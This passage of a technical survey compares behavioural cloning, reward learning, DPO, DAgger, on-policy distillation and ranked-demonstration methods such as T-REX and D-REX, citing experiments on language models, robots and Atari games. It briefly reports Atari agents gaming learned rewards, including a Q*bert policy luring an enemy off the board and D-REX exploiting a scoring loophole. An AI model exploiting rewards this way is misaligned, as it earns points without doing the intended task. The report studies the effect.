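Both results fit the explanation, but each could have another cause. Two-word summaries leave little room for one policy to be better than another. With ROUGE-L, the reward model isn't given the reference for a new post, so it may have learned a poor reward. The theory also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the full dataset is still far too small to determine the policy. The experiments therefore support a link between the reward model's advantage and the kind of task, but they do not yet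 measure how much of that advantage arises because judging is simpler than doing.

### A challenge to the explanation

The strongest reply concerns the accuracy of the judges. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO trains, which score an answer by how much its probability has risen relative to the starting policy:

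$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones, so having to learn both does not explain why it judges less accurately. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, that factor is about 20. A model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly can learn to judge perfectly and still answer correctly only about 20 times in a billion.

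One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking such a route is easy, but no known efficient method finds one in every network that has one. On new networks, a 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model told correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, even though the implicit model never generated a correct cycle.

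Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to wording instead. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to reflect meaning, while an implicit reward model depends more on the exact tokens. In one experiment, they trained both kinds on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The ordinary models ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models got about 2% right, far below chance, because training on one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

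In larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models trained on chat data were more accurate than implicit reward models on new chat answers and on paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so ordinary reward models do not always generalise better.

These findings weaken one part of Swamy and colleagues' case, the idea that DPO's scores are less accurate because generation is hard. They don't show that a good judge is enough to produce good answers. The Hamiltonian-cycle model could recognise a solution but still needed a way to find one, which reinforcement learning provides in the reward-first route.

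### When fitting a reward first helps or hurts

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses which route does better when one of the networks is too limited for its task. The table compares the routes by the true reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
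|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy network cannot | Reward-first is at least as good | Either can win; equal if both networks can represent the same rewards |

When a policy is too weak to be optimal, the reward-first route can find the achievable policy with the highest reward, whereas DPO finds the one that best predicts people's choices, and these may differ. Giving DPO fresh judgements of the policy's own answers, from the true source of preferences, doesn't always remove the difference in reward. When the reward model is the weak part, fitting it first loses information that DPO could have used. When both networks are limited in the same way, DPO with fresh judgements can beat both the reward-first route and ordinary DPO. Those judgements come from the true source of preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues' version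 of DPO used only a learned reward model to judge the new answers.

In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Shi and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and let reinforcement learning use the true reward directly, reinforcement learning beat DPO with fresh judgements. When they instead learned a reward with most of the reward model's layers frozen, DPO won. They also attribute an older result to a weak reward model. In the 2023 experiments that introduced DPO, it beat reinforcement learning that used a reward model started from GPT-2 and trained for only three passes.

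Limited data can favour the reward-first route even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. The optimal policy depends on all d, because the best first token also depends on what might come next. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted reward shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. If ten of 1,000 features matter, the errors are roughly 69/n and 1,000/n, so the reward model needs about a fourteenth of the data to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

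That rate depends on searching for the right small set of features, which is generally impractical when there are many to choose from. The proven error for an efficient method is about √(k log d/n). The proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only when n is at least around d², a million in this example, and there the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that a simple reward can save data, but not that a practical algorithm can achieve the saving. The paper's experiments give some practical support. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit ones as data became scarcer.

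### From preferences back to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues compare training on fixed preferences with training on the policy's own scored samples. They don't compare a learned reward with BC on demonstrations. The only pure BC in their results is the SFT policy, which learned from different data, about 117,000 summaries.

Swamy and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to SFT, and cite experiments with IRL on language models as support. They also prove a limit on what practice alone can add. SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In a simple linear version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in SFT, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one and the model's own answers therefore contribute nothing on average. So if learning from demonstrations through a reward beats SFT, the advantage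 must come from something else, such as allowing only simple rewards.

Theoretical work on learning from demonstrations supports such an advantage. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes only that the true reward belongs to a known class, not that the learner can copy the expert. The learner looks for a policy that does well under every reward in that class. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) also make their assumption about the reward in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A math problem may have millions of correct write-ups, and a small policy class has to capture which one a particular expert would choose, while a reward class only has to capture what makes an answer correct. They prove that, for an expert who always answers optimally, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class.

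Maximum likelihood, the objective behind SFT, can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true reward accepts 11 and a false reward accepts 10. The only answer both accept is the one the expert always gives. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which picks uniformly among the answers one reward accepts. The false reward's policy gives the expert's answer a probability of 1/10, while the true reward's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward's policy, regardless of the number of demonstrations, and the learner answers correctly only 10% of the time. Allowing every possible distribution over accepted answers doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can then memorise the training questions and still give wrong answers to new ones.

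In Joshi and colleagues' alternative, the learner keeps a weight for each candidate reward, starting at 1. For every question, it gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the most total weight, and then sees the expert's answer. It deletes the candidates that reject the expert's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's. The total weight never grows, because the candidates that accepted the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those that accepted the expert's. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so after M mistakes 2ᴹ can't exceed the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which of its answers were wrong.

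This result is the closest theoretical support for learning a reward instead of cloning the expert, since both methods receive only demonstrations. However, it covers only how much data a learner needs. The algorithm is computationally infeasible for a language model writing long texts, because it has to track every candidate reward and search all possible answers for the best-supported one.

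## The case for feedback on the learner's own attempts

Supporters of a third position think the choice between fitting a policy and fitting a reward matters less than whether the learner gets corrected in the situations its own actions lead to. A policy cloned from a careful driver may have been trained on thousands of hours of good driving, none of which shows how to get out of a skid.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the idea through chess. A beginner who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions that beginners rarely reach. A beginner who plays alone reaches relevant positions, but learns only the final result, not which moves decided it. A coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves solves both problems.

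### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the records, as in BC.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each state it reached.
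3. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and retrains on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the final one.

The learner normally stays in control during step 2, so the expert also labels the states the learner reaches after making mistakes. In early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

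Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track floating in space. In each round, a person labelled one lap, or about 1,000 data points. A controller trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller trained only on the planner's play often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from the planner's data, while one trained with DAgger learned to get free. Neither method used a reward in training, and both were judged by how well they played.

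The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a wrong guess about one letter affects only the guess about the next. Plain imitation identified 83.6% of characters correctly, and DAgger 85.5%.

### What one wrong action can cost

How much DAgger helps in theory depends on how easily the expert could repair the learner's mistakes. The recoverability parameter μ measures this as the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

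$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\Big(Q_h^{\pi_E}\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big)_+$$

Here $Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Suppose a driver earns up to 1 point per step. If the expert can always recover from a steering mistake within three steps, μ is about 3, but if a mistake can send the car over a cliff, μ can be as large as H.

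Now suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the learner reaches. Let the expert take over just before the last step, then one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Each change gives the expert one more decision, which reduces the loss by at most μ if the two disagreed about it. Over H steps, the learner's total loss is at most μHε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and μ = 3, it loses at most 3 points. A clone with the same error rate in the expert's states could lose about 50 in the worst case.

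When the learner can represent a deterministic expert, the error rate shrinks as the number of episodes n grows, which gives the bound

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\mu H\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

### The reply from behavioural cloning

Foster and colleagues compare this with their own bound for BC with logarithmic loss, R log|Π|/n. If the reward per step can be up to 1, R equals H, and DAgger's bound is lower only when μ is below 1. In the earlier 100-step example, where BC needed 1,000 demonstrations, DAgger's bound with μ = 3 requires 3,000 episodes, each with an expert available. Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states, two actions and μ = 1 on which every algorithm, interactive or not, has regret of at least order H/n, so a tighter proof could not lower DAgger's bound below that order.

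They also identify cases where interaction does help. If the learner fits a separate policy for each of the 100 steps, BC needs 100,000 demonstrations in the same example, while DAgger needs about 3,000 episodes, ignoring a logarithmic term. In another case, the expert's first move is random in a complicated way, but a simple second move can correct any first move. BC has to learn the complicated first move, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

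The kart and Mario experiments probably fall outside the theorem for a different reason: the learner couldn't represent the expert. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. The Mario planner had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future, while the learner had only a grid of visible features. If even the best policy in the class makes some error, the BC guarantee based on step-by-step errors includes that error multiplied by RH. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, which may partly explain why extra laps didn't help the kart.

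### A stronger model as the expert

DAgger needs an expert who is willing to label thousands of states. For language models, a stronger model can do this work. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token. The student's score for token $y_t$ is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

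where $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.9 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.6. This version grades the student's choice without naming a better one, though others compare the two models' probabilities for many or all possible tokens.

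On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who started with a model that had learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning, which usually relies on a checkable reward in mathematics, raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. Starting from the same model, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

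In its own experiment, Thinking Machines raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same exam from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates by extrapolation that SFT would have needed about two million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times the compute.

These figures leave out training the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in seven to ten times fewer training steps, because distillation only had to pass on a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found. So distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning only when somebody has already trained a suitable teacher.

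### Is it the student's own attempts that help?

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the classic argument for practice carries over to text. A driver can steer back to the middle of the road, but a language model cannot delete a token. A model that reasons at length does have some form of recovery, since it can write that it made a mistake and try again.

On-policy distillation and SFT differ both in who writes the answers and in how the student learns from them, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied these separately. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, using either the student's answers or the teacher's. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's answers and 73%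 with the teacher's.

The training objective made more difference. Forward KL, which mainly penalises the student for missing tokens that the teacher favours, gave 71% to 73% in every setting. Reverse KL, which mainly penalises it for favouring tokens that the teacher finds unlikely, gave 35% to 72% and worked better when the student trained on its own answers. Training on them also helped the student generalise to harder arithmetic problems under both objectives, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning with a checkable reward.

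Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation* that collecting new attempts throughout training can even be worse than reusing old ones. They sampled answers from the student once, before training, and used only those. This beat standard on-policy distillation on 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and trained up to 11.4 times faster. One student with 4 billion parameters scored 18.3% on four recent mathematics competitions before training, 44.9% after standard on-policy distillation, and 57.4% after distillation on the fixed answers.

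Their explanation is that the teacher also needs familiar text to judge well. During standard on-policy distillation, a student's answers can grow longer and fall into loops of self-correction, and the teacher's scores become less useful on text unlike anything it would write. The fixed answers helped most when student and teacher began with different preferences about the next token. For a pair that already agreed closely, both methods reached 74.1%. On the two pairs where Zhao and colleagues made the comparison, the student's old answers still worked better than answers written by the teacher. This supports training on the learner's own attempts, but they don't have to be its latest ones, and the judge has to be reliable in the states they reach. With DAgger the judge normally is reliable, since a human driver knows what to do almost anywhere on a road.

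Feedback from a capable teacher can also focus on the wrong things. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in mathematical answers, teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as much on tokens related to style as on mathematical ones, so much of the training went into making the student sound like its teacher. The paper's alternative keeps an update only when it also fits the direction in which earlier training moved the student. This improved average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 7.8 to 10.4 points.

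### A model that teaches itself

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model without a stronger teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is essentially the same model with a demonstration added to its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt.

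This comparison with SFT is fairer than most because both methods use the same demonstrations. On science questions, self-distillation beat SFT by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with a 14-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT because it was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt. In another test, the 7-billion-parameter model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 98% of indirect questions about them correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and took four times as long to train.

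Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on fixed answers from the same teacher. On the tool-use test, this worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as training on the student's own answers. This result seems to conflict with the near-tie that Piskorz and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher sees a demonstration that the student doesn't, whereas both models in Piskorz and colleagues' experiment see the same prompt. A student that copies a better-informed teacher learns to make choices that depend on information it doesn't have, much like a Mario player copying a planner that can see the future.

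### Robots that practise

In robotics, much of the feedback still comes from people. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that starts with imitation and improves through practice. The system first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks, then on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task itself. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator watches some attempts and can take over to correct a mistake.

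The system then fits a value function, a network that predicts from camera images how many steps remain until success. If the prediction falls from 400 to 300 while the robot takes 50 steps, the robot has gained 50 steps on the prediction. If it falls only to 380, the robot has lost 30. The system retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with each action labeled positive or negative according to whether its gain exceeded a threshold. The operator's corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot works on its own, the policy receives the positive label as an input, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

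The reward in this system is a fixed formula, with a penalty for every step and a large one for failure. The formula uses the human success labels directly, and the learned part is the forecast of future reward.

Amin and colleagues tested the system on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

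The researchers don't think corrections alone would have been enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, operators are inconsistent, and a correction can't teach subtle qualities such as overall speed. In their system, corrections fix large mistakes and help the robot find behaviour it wouldn't discover alone, while the value function identifies smaller improvements. The results support the case for practice, but they also suggest that a reward adds something that corrected actions don't.

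### Where new information comes from

Swamy and colleagues object that practice adds no human information if a model fitted to old data scores the attempts. The strength of this objection depends on who or what supplies the feedback.

| Method | Feedback on the learner's attempts | New information during practice |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The expert's preferred action in each state | New labels from the expert |
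| Physical Intelligence's robots | Success labels, corrections and a value function | New human input, and the results of the robot's actions |
| On-policy distillation | A stronger model's token probabilities | The teacher's knowledge, but nothing new from people |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | The same model's probabilities after seeing a demonstration | None from people |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model | Scores fitted to earlier comparisons | None from people |

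The objection therefore doesn't apply to DAgger or the robots, but their results can't show that practice is valuable in itself, because each round also adds more human work. In on-policy distillation, the student can learn things from the teacher that weren't in the student's own data. Self-distillation can also add new information if the teacher sees more than the original demonstration. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes versions in which the teacher also sees feedback on the attempt it is scoring.

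Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is a better test of the objection, since the demonstrations and the teacher stayed the same and the student still did better by training on its own answers. This result is consistent with the information argument, which sets an upper limit on what a learner could extract from its data. SFT may extract less. A demonstration, combined with what the model already knows, can imply the right response to many mistakes that the demonstrator never made. SFT trains the model only along the demonstrated path, whereas self-distillation trains it on some of those implied responses, in the states where it will need them.

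## How good the demonstrator is

Behavioral cloning is only guaranteed to do well relative to the expert it copies, so a perfect clone of a chess player who wins half their games will also win half.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) note in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that a clone can do slightly better than a demonstrator whose mistakes are roughly random. Suppose a driver passes 20 junctions on the way home and has a 90% chance of taking the correct turn at each. The driver gets home without a wrong turn on about 12% of trips, but a clone that always takes the driver's most common turn at each junction does so every time. If the driver always goes wrong at the same junction, the clone will too. To improve on a habit like that, the learner needs some information about which behaviour is better.

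### Robot operators of different skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much a demonstrator's skill matters to a clone. Six people steered robot arms remotely to record demonstrations of several tasks, 50 per person for each task. Two of them were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The benchmark, known as robomimic, also includes 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator. For two easy tasks, it adds recordings of a reinforcement learning agent at different points in its training, ranging from clumsy to expert.

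In the Square task, the robot must pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in simulation for BC, for BC with a network that remembers recent steps, and for BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method. BCQ estimates the future reward of actions similar to the recorded ones and picks the action with the highest estimate. It used a true reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

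| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | BC | BC with memory | BCQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two inexperienced operators | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
| Two adequate operators | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Two experienced operators | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Inexperienced and experienced pairs | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |

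With the same number of demonstrations, BC succeeded more than twice as often after copying the experienced pair as after copying the inexperienced one. BCQ did worse than BC on each of these datasets, even though it also had the reward.

The order reversed on the agent's recordings, where BCQ lifted a small cube 91.3% of the time and BC 65.3%. But CQL, another offline reinforcement learning method, did not beat BC. It scored 64.0% on the same data, and 1.3% on the agent's recordings of moving a can between bins, where BC scored 64.7%.

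BCQ may have gained more from the agent's data because a half-trained agent often fails, so a reward for success separates good attempts from bad ones. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Discern* that every complete human demonstration of the Square task ends with the nut on the rod. A reward for success therefore hardly distinguishes a clumsy operator from a skilled one, except by how long they took.

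That can't be the whole explanation. In another test, one operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and tossing it outside the bin in the other. The reward now marked half the recordings as failures, yet BCQ succeeded only 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for BC, which imitated the failures as well as the successes.

### Memory and mixed styles

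Mandlekar and colleagues point to two other ways human data differ from an agent's. People act on more than what they can see at that moment, and different people do the same task differently.

For example, an operator may close the gripper, wait a moment and then lift. The recordings then contain the same view with two different actions, and only the elapsed time shows which one is right, which a network without memory cannot track. In the Transport task, where one robot arm passes a hammer to another, adding memory raised BC's success rate from 17.3% to 71.3% with demonstrations from a single experienced operator. A good demonstrator is therefore not enough if the network lacks information that the demonstrator used. On the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, memory lowered success from 29.3% to 19.3% when the network received exact object positions, but raised it from 20.0% to 67.3%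 when the network worked from camera images.

Mixed styles cause a different problem. If one operator steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network that predicts a single average action may steer straight into it. Mandlekar and colleagues used networks that could give high probability to several separate actions. When they switched to networks that predict a single action, success on data from several operators fell significantly, by 58% of its earlier value in one version of the Transport task.

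Memory may help with mixed styles too, because recent steps show which style the robot has started to follow. On the Square task, memory added 5 points with one operator's data and 25 points with data from all six. The six were also less skilled on average than the single operator, so this comparison doesn't fully separate style from skill. In a more revealing comparison, the inexperienced pair's recordings were added to the experienced pair's, which lowered the average quality of the data. BC's success rate fell from 58.7% to 46.7% without memory, but rose from 66.0% to 73.3% with it.

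The same problem could explain part of BCQ's weakness. Its estimates of future reward depend on the current state, but the same view can lead to different futures depending on which manoeuvre the operator is carrying out. A method that combined such estimates with memory scored 75.3% on the paired can recordings, compared with 70.0% for BC with memory. The difference is small for an average of three training runs.

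### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

One way to keep poor demonstrations from hurting a clone is to remove them. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning*, did this in a competition where a three-fingered robot had to push or lift a cube. The organisers supplied recordings of trained policies, with a true reward for every step. On recordings from an expert policy, BC beat the offline reinforcement learning methods the team tried, but no method did well on recordings that mixed experts with weaker policies.

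For pushing, the team could largely solve the problem by keeping only the highest-scoring attempts. The mixed data averaged a return of 429, against 660 for the expert data, and the weak attempts were easy to identify. For lifting, the averages were closer, at 851 and 1,064, and the scores overlapped. Experts sometimes failed, so a low score didn't prove that a weak policy had made the attempt. Keeping only the top 10% left mostly expert data, but too little to train a robust policy.

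The team therefore trained a classifier to recognise the expert's behaviour. It used the top 10% of attempts as examples of the expert and made counterexamples by replacing the states, the actions or both with random ones. The classifier then estimated the probability that each step in the mixed data came from the expert. The team kept attempts whose average probability was above about 0.95, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated this until the selection stopped changing. BC on the selected attempts beat every other entry, including those that used offline reinforcement learning. The team also tripled its data by rotating the recordings to match the robot's symmetry, so filtering alone doesn't explain the result.

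A learned measure of quality can do the same job when no reward is available. Kuhar and colleagues split the 300 robomimic demonstrations of the Square task into two halves. They trained a network on quality labels from one half to score short segments of a demonstration, then used the scores to pick 50 demonstrations from the other half. When the two halves came from different operators, BC with memory succeeded 44% of the time on the selected demonstrations and 20% on a random 50. Perfect selection would have given 46%. On a real robot that stacked cubes, selection raised success from 50% to 80%, although the researchers ran only ten trials. The scoring network is effectively a learned reward, but it only chooses between recordings, so no policy can learn to exploit its errors.

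These comparisons held the number of demonstrations fixed, so they don't show whether discarding poor demonstrations is better than using them all. The robomimic results suggest that this depends on whether the network has memory. BC with memory scored 78.0% with all 300 demonstrations and 66.0% with only the experienced pair's 100. BC without memory did better with the experienced pair's 100, scoring 58.7% compared with 52.7% for all 300.

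More recent methods try to keep the poor data without imitating it as much as the good data. The Physical Intelligence robots described above trained on both good and bad actions, with a label to tell them apart. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method that infers different levels of expertise within a dataset without an expert ranking the demonstrations.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

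Filtering can bring a clone up to the level of the best demonstrations, but a learned reward can go beyond them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed this with an algorithm called T-REX. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that favours the demonstrations, so poor demonstrations lead to a poor reward. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

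Suppose a player of Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, records several games and ranks them from worst to best. A reward that increases with the number of missing bricks explains the ranking. It also scores a wall with more missing bricks above any wall in the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can then search for a way to clear that many.

In the main Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained agent and ranked them by the game's true score. T-REX sampled 6,000 pairs of short clips for most games and used the Bradley-Terry model to train a network to assign a higher total reward to the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration. The researchers hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't use them. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

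In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations. The table shows the scores, along with those of D-REX, a follow-up method that needs no human ranking. The two studies used different demonstrations, and each learner's score is the best average from three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | BC on D-REX's demonstrations |
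|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 30 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 83 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 530 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It scored no points in the eighth, Hero, a maze game with several objectives. In Pong it beat the demonstrations but lost on average, because the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

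The huge Q\*bert score is also less impressive than it looks. The learned reward didn't track the true score well, but the policy found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In the later study, D-REX exploited a known Q\*bert loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

T-REX also worked with recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. It beat the best human score in three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. It did worse than the humans in Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, which both involve mazes, and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

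Only one of the Atari experiments used human rankings. Brown and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of the agent's games and asked which was better. The majority choice agreed with the true score between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the choices were least accurate, its score fell from 587 with perfect rankings to almost zero. But in Beam Rider it did as well as with perfect rankings, even though the choices were only 63% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't predict whether the reward will work.

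### When a learner can beat its teacher

D-REX produces its own rankings by deliberately making a cloned policy worse. It trains a policy by BC and then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones, from 2% to 100% of them on Atari. It ranks attempts with less noise higher, on the assumption that they are better, and passes the ranking to T-REX. In Brown and colleagues' tests, D-REX was given ten unranked demonstrations per game and beat the best one in six of seven games. Rewarding the policy only for staying alive did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

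They also proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_E)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

J is the true return and π\* is the best possible policy, so the left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour differs from the best policy's, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.99, the largest reward error is 0.01, and the learner's behaviour matches the best policy's in the relevant features, then the right side is 2. The learner is then certain to outperform any demonstrator whose discounted return is more than 2 points below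 the best possible.

A mediocre demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, provided the learned reward is accurate and reinforcement learning can optimise it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward. It does fit some of the evidence. Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with Ibarz and colleagues' Atari system, whose demonstrations scored on average 38 times higher than T-REX's. Ibarz's system beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite using 3,400 comparisons collected during training, while T-REX needed at most 66 per game. The systems also used different learning algorithms, so the quality of the demonstrations is only one possible reason for the difference.

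A learned reward can fail even when the demonstrator leaves plenty of room to improve. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 55 and the best possible policy about 182, but T-REX's policy covered only 7 because its learned reward did not correlate strongly enough with the true one.

D-REX also depends on noise making a policy steadily worse. Brown and colleagues found this nearly true in their tests, but *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that it may fail on more complex tasks. The paper's other objection, which also applies to T-REX, is that D-REX fits the reward once and then leaves it fixed, so a policy that reaches states unlike the demonstrations has to rely on unchecked scores.

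### When people judge better than they write

In language tasks, people can often recognise a better answer than they would write, but BC cannot use this ability. Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised training pushes a model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones, and penalises an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym. A reader comparing two summaries can penalise the invented fact and ignore the synonym.

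The 2020 summarisation experiment shows how much the demonstrator's quality can matter. Labellers gave full marks to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries, against 20% for an SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human references. Even after an adjustment for length, they preferred the feedback model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

The references were fairly easy to beat, though, because the Reddit users who wrote them weren't writing for the labellers. On a separate set of news articles, labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases where the labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. Those references came from highlights on news sites, which were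 often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Good writers can therefore be poor demonstrators if they wrote for another purpose.

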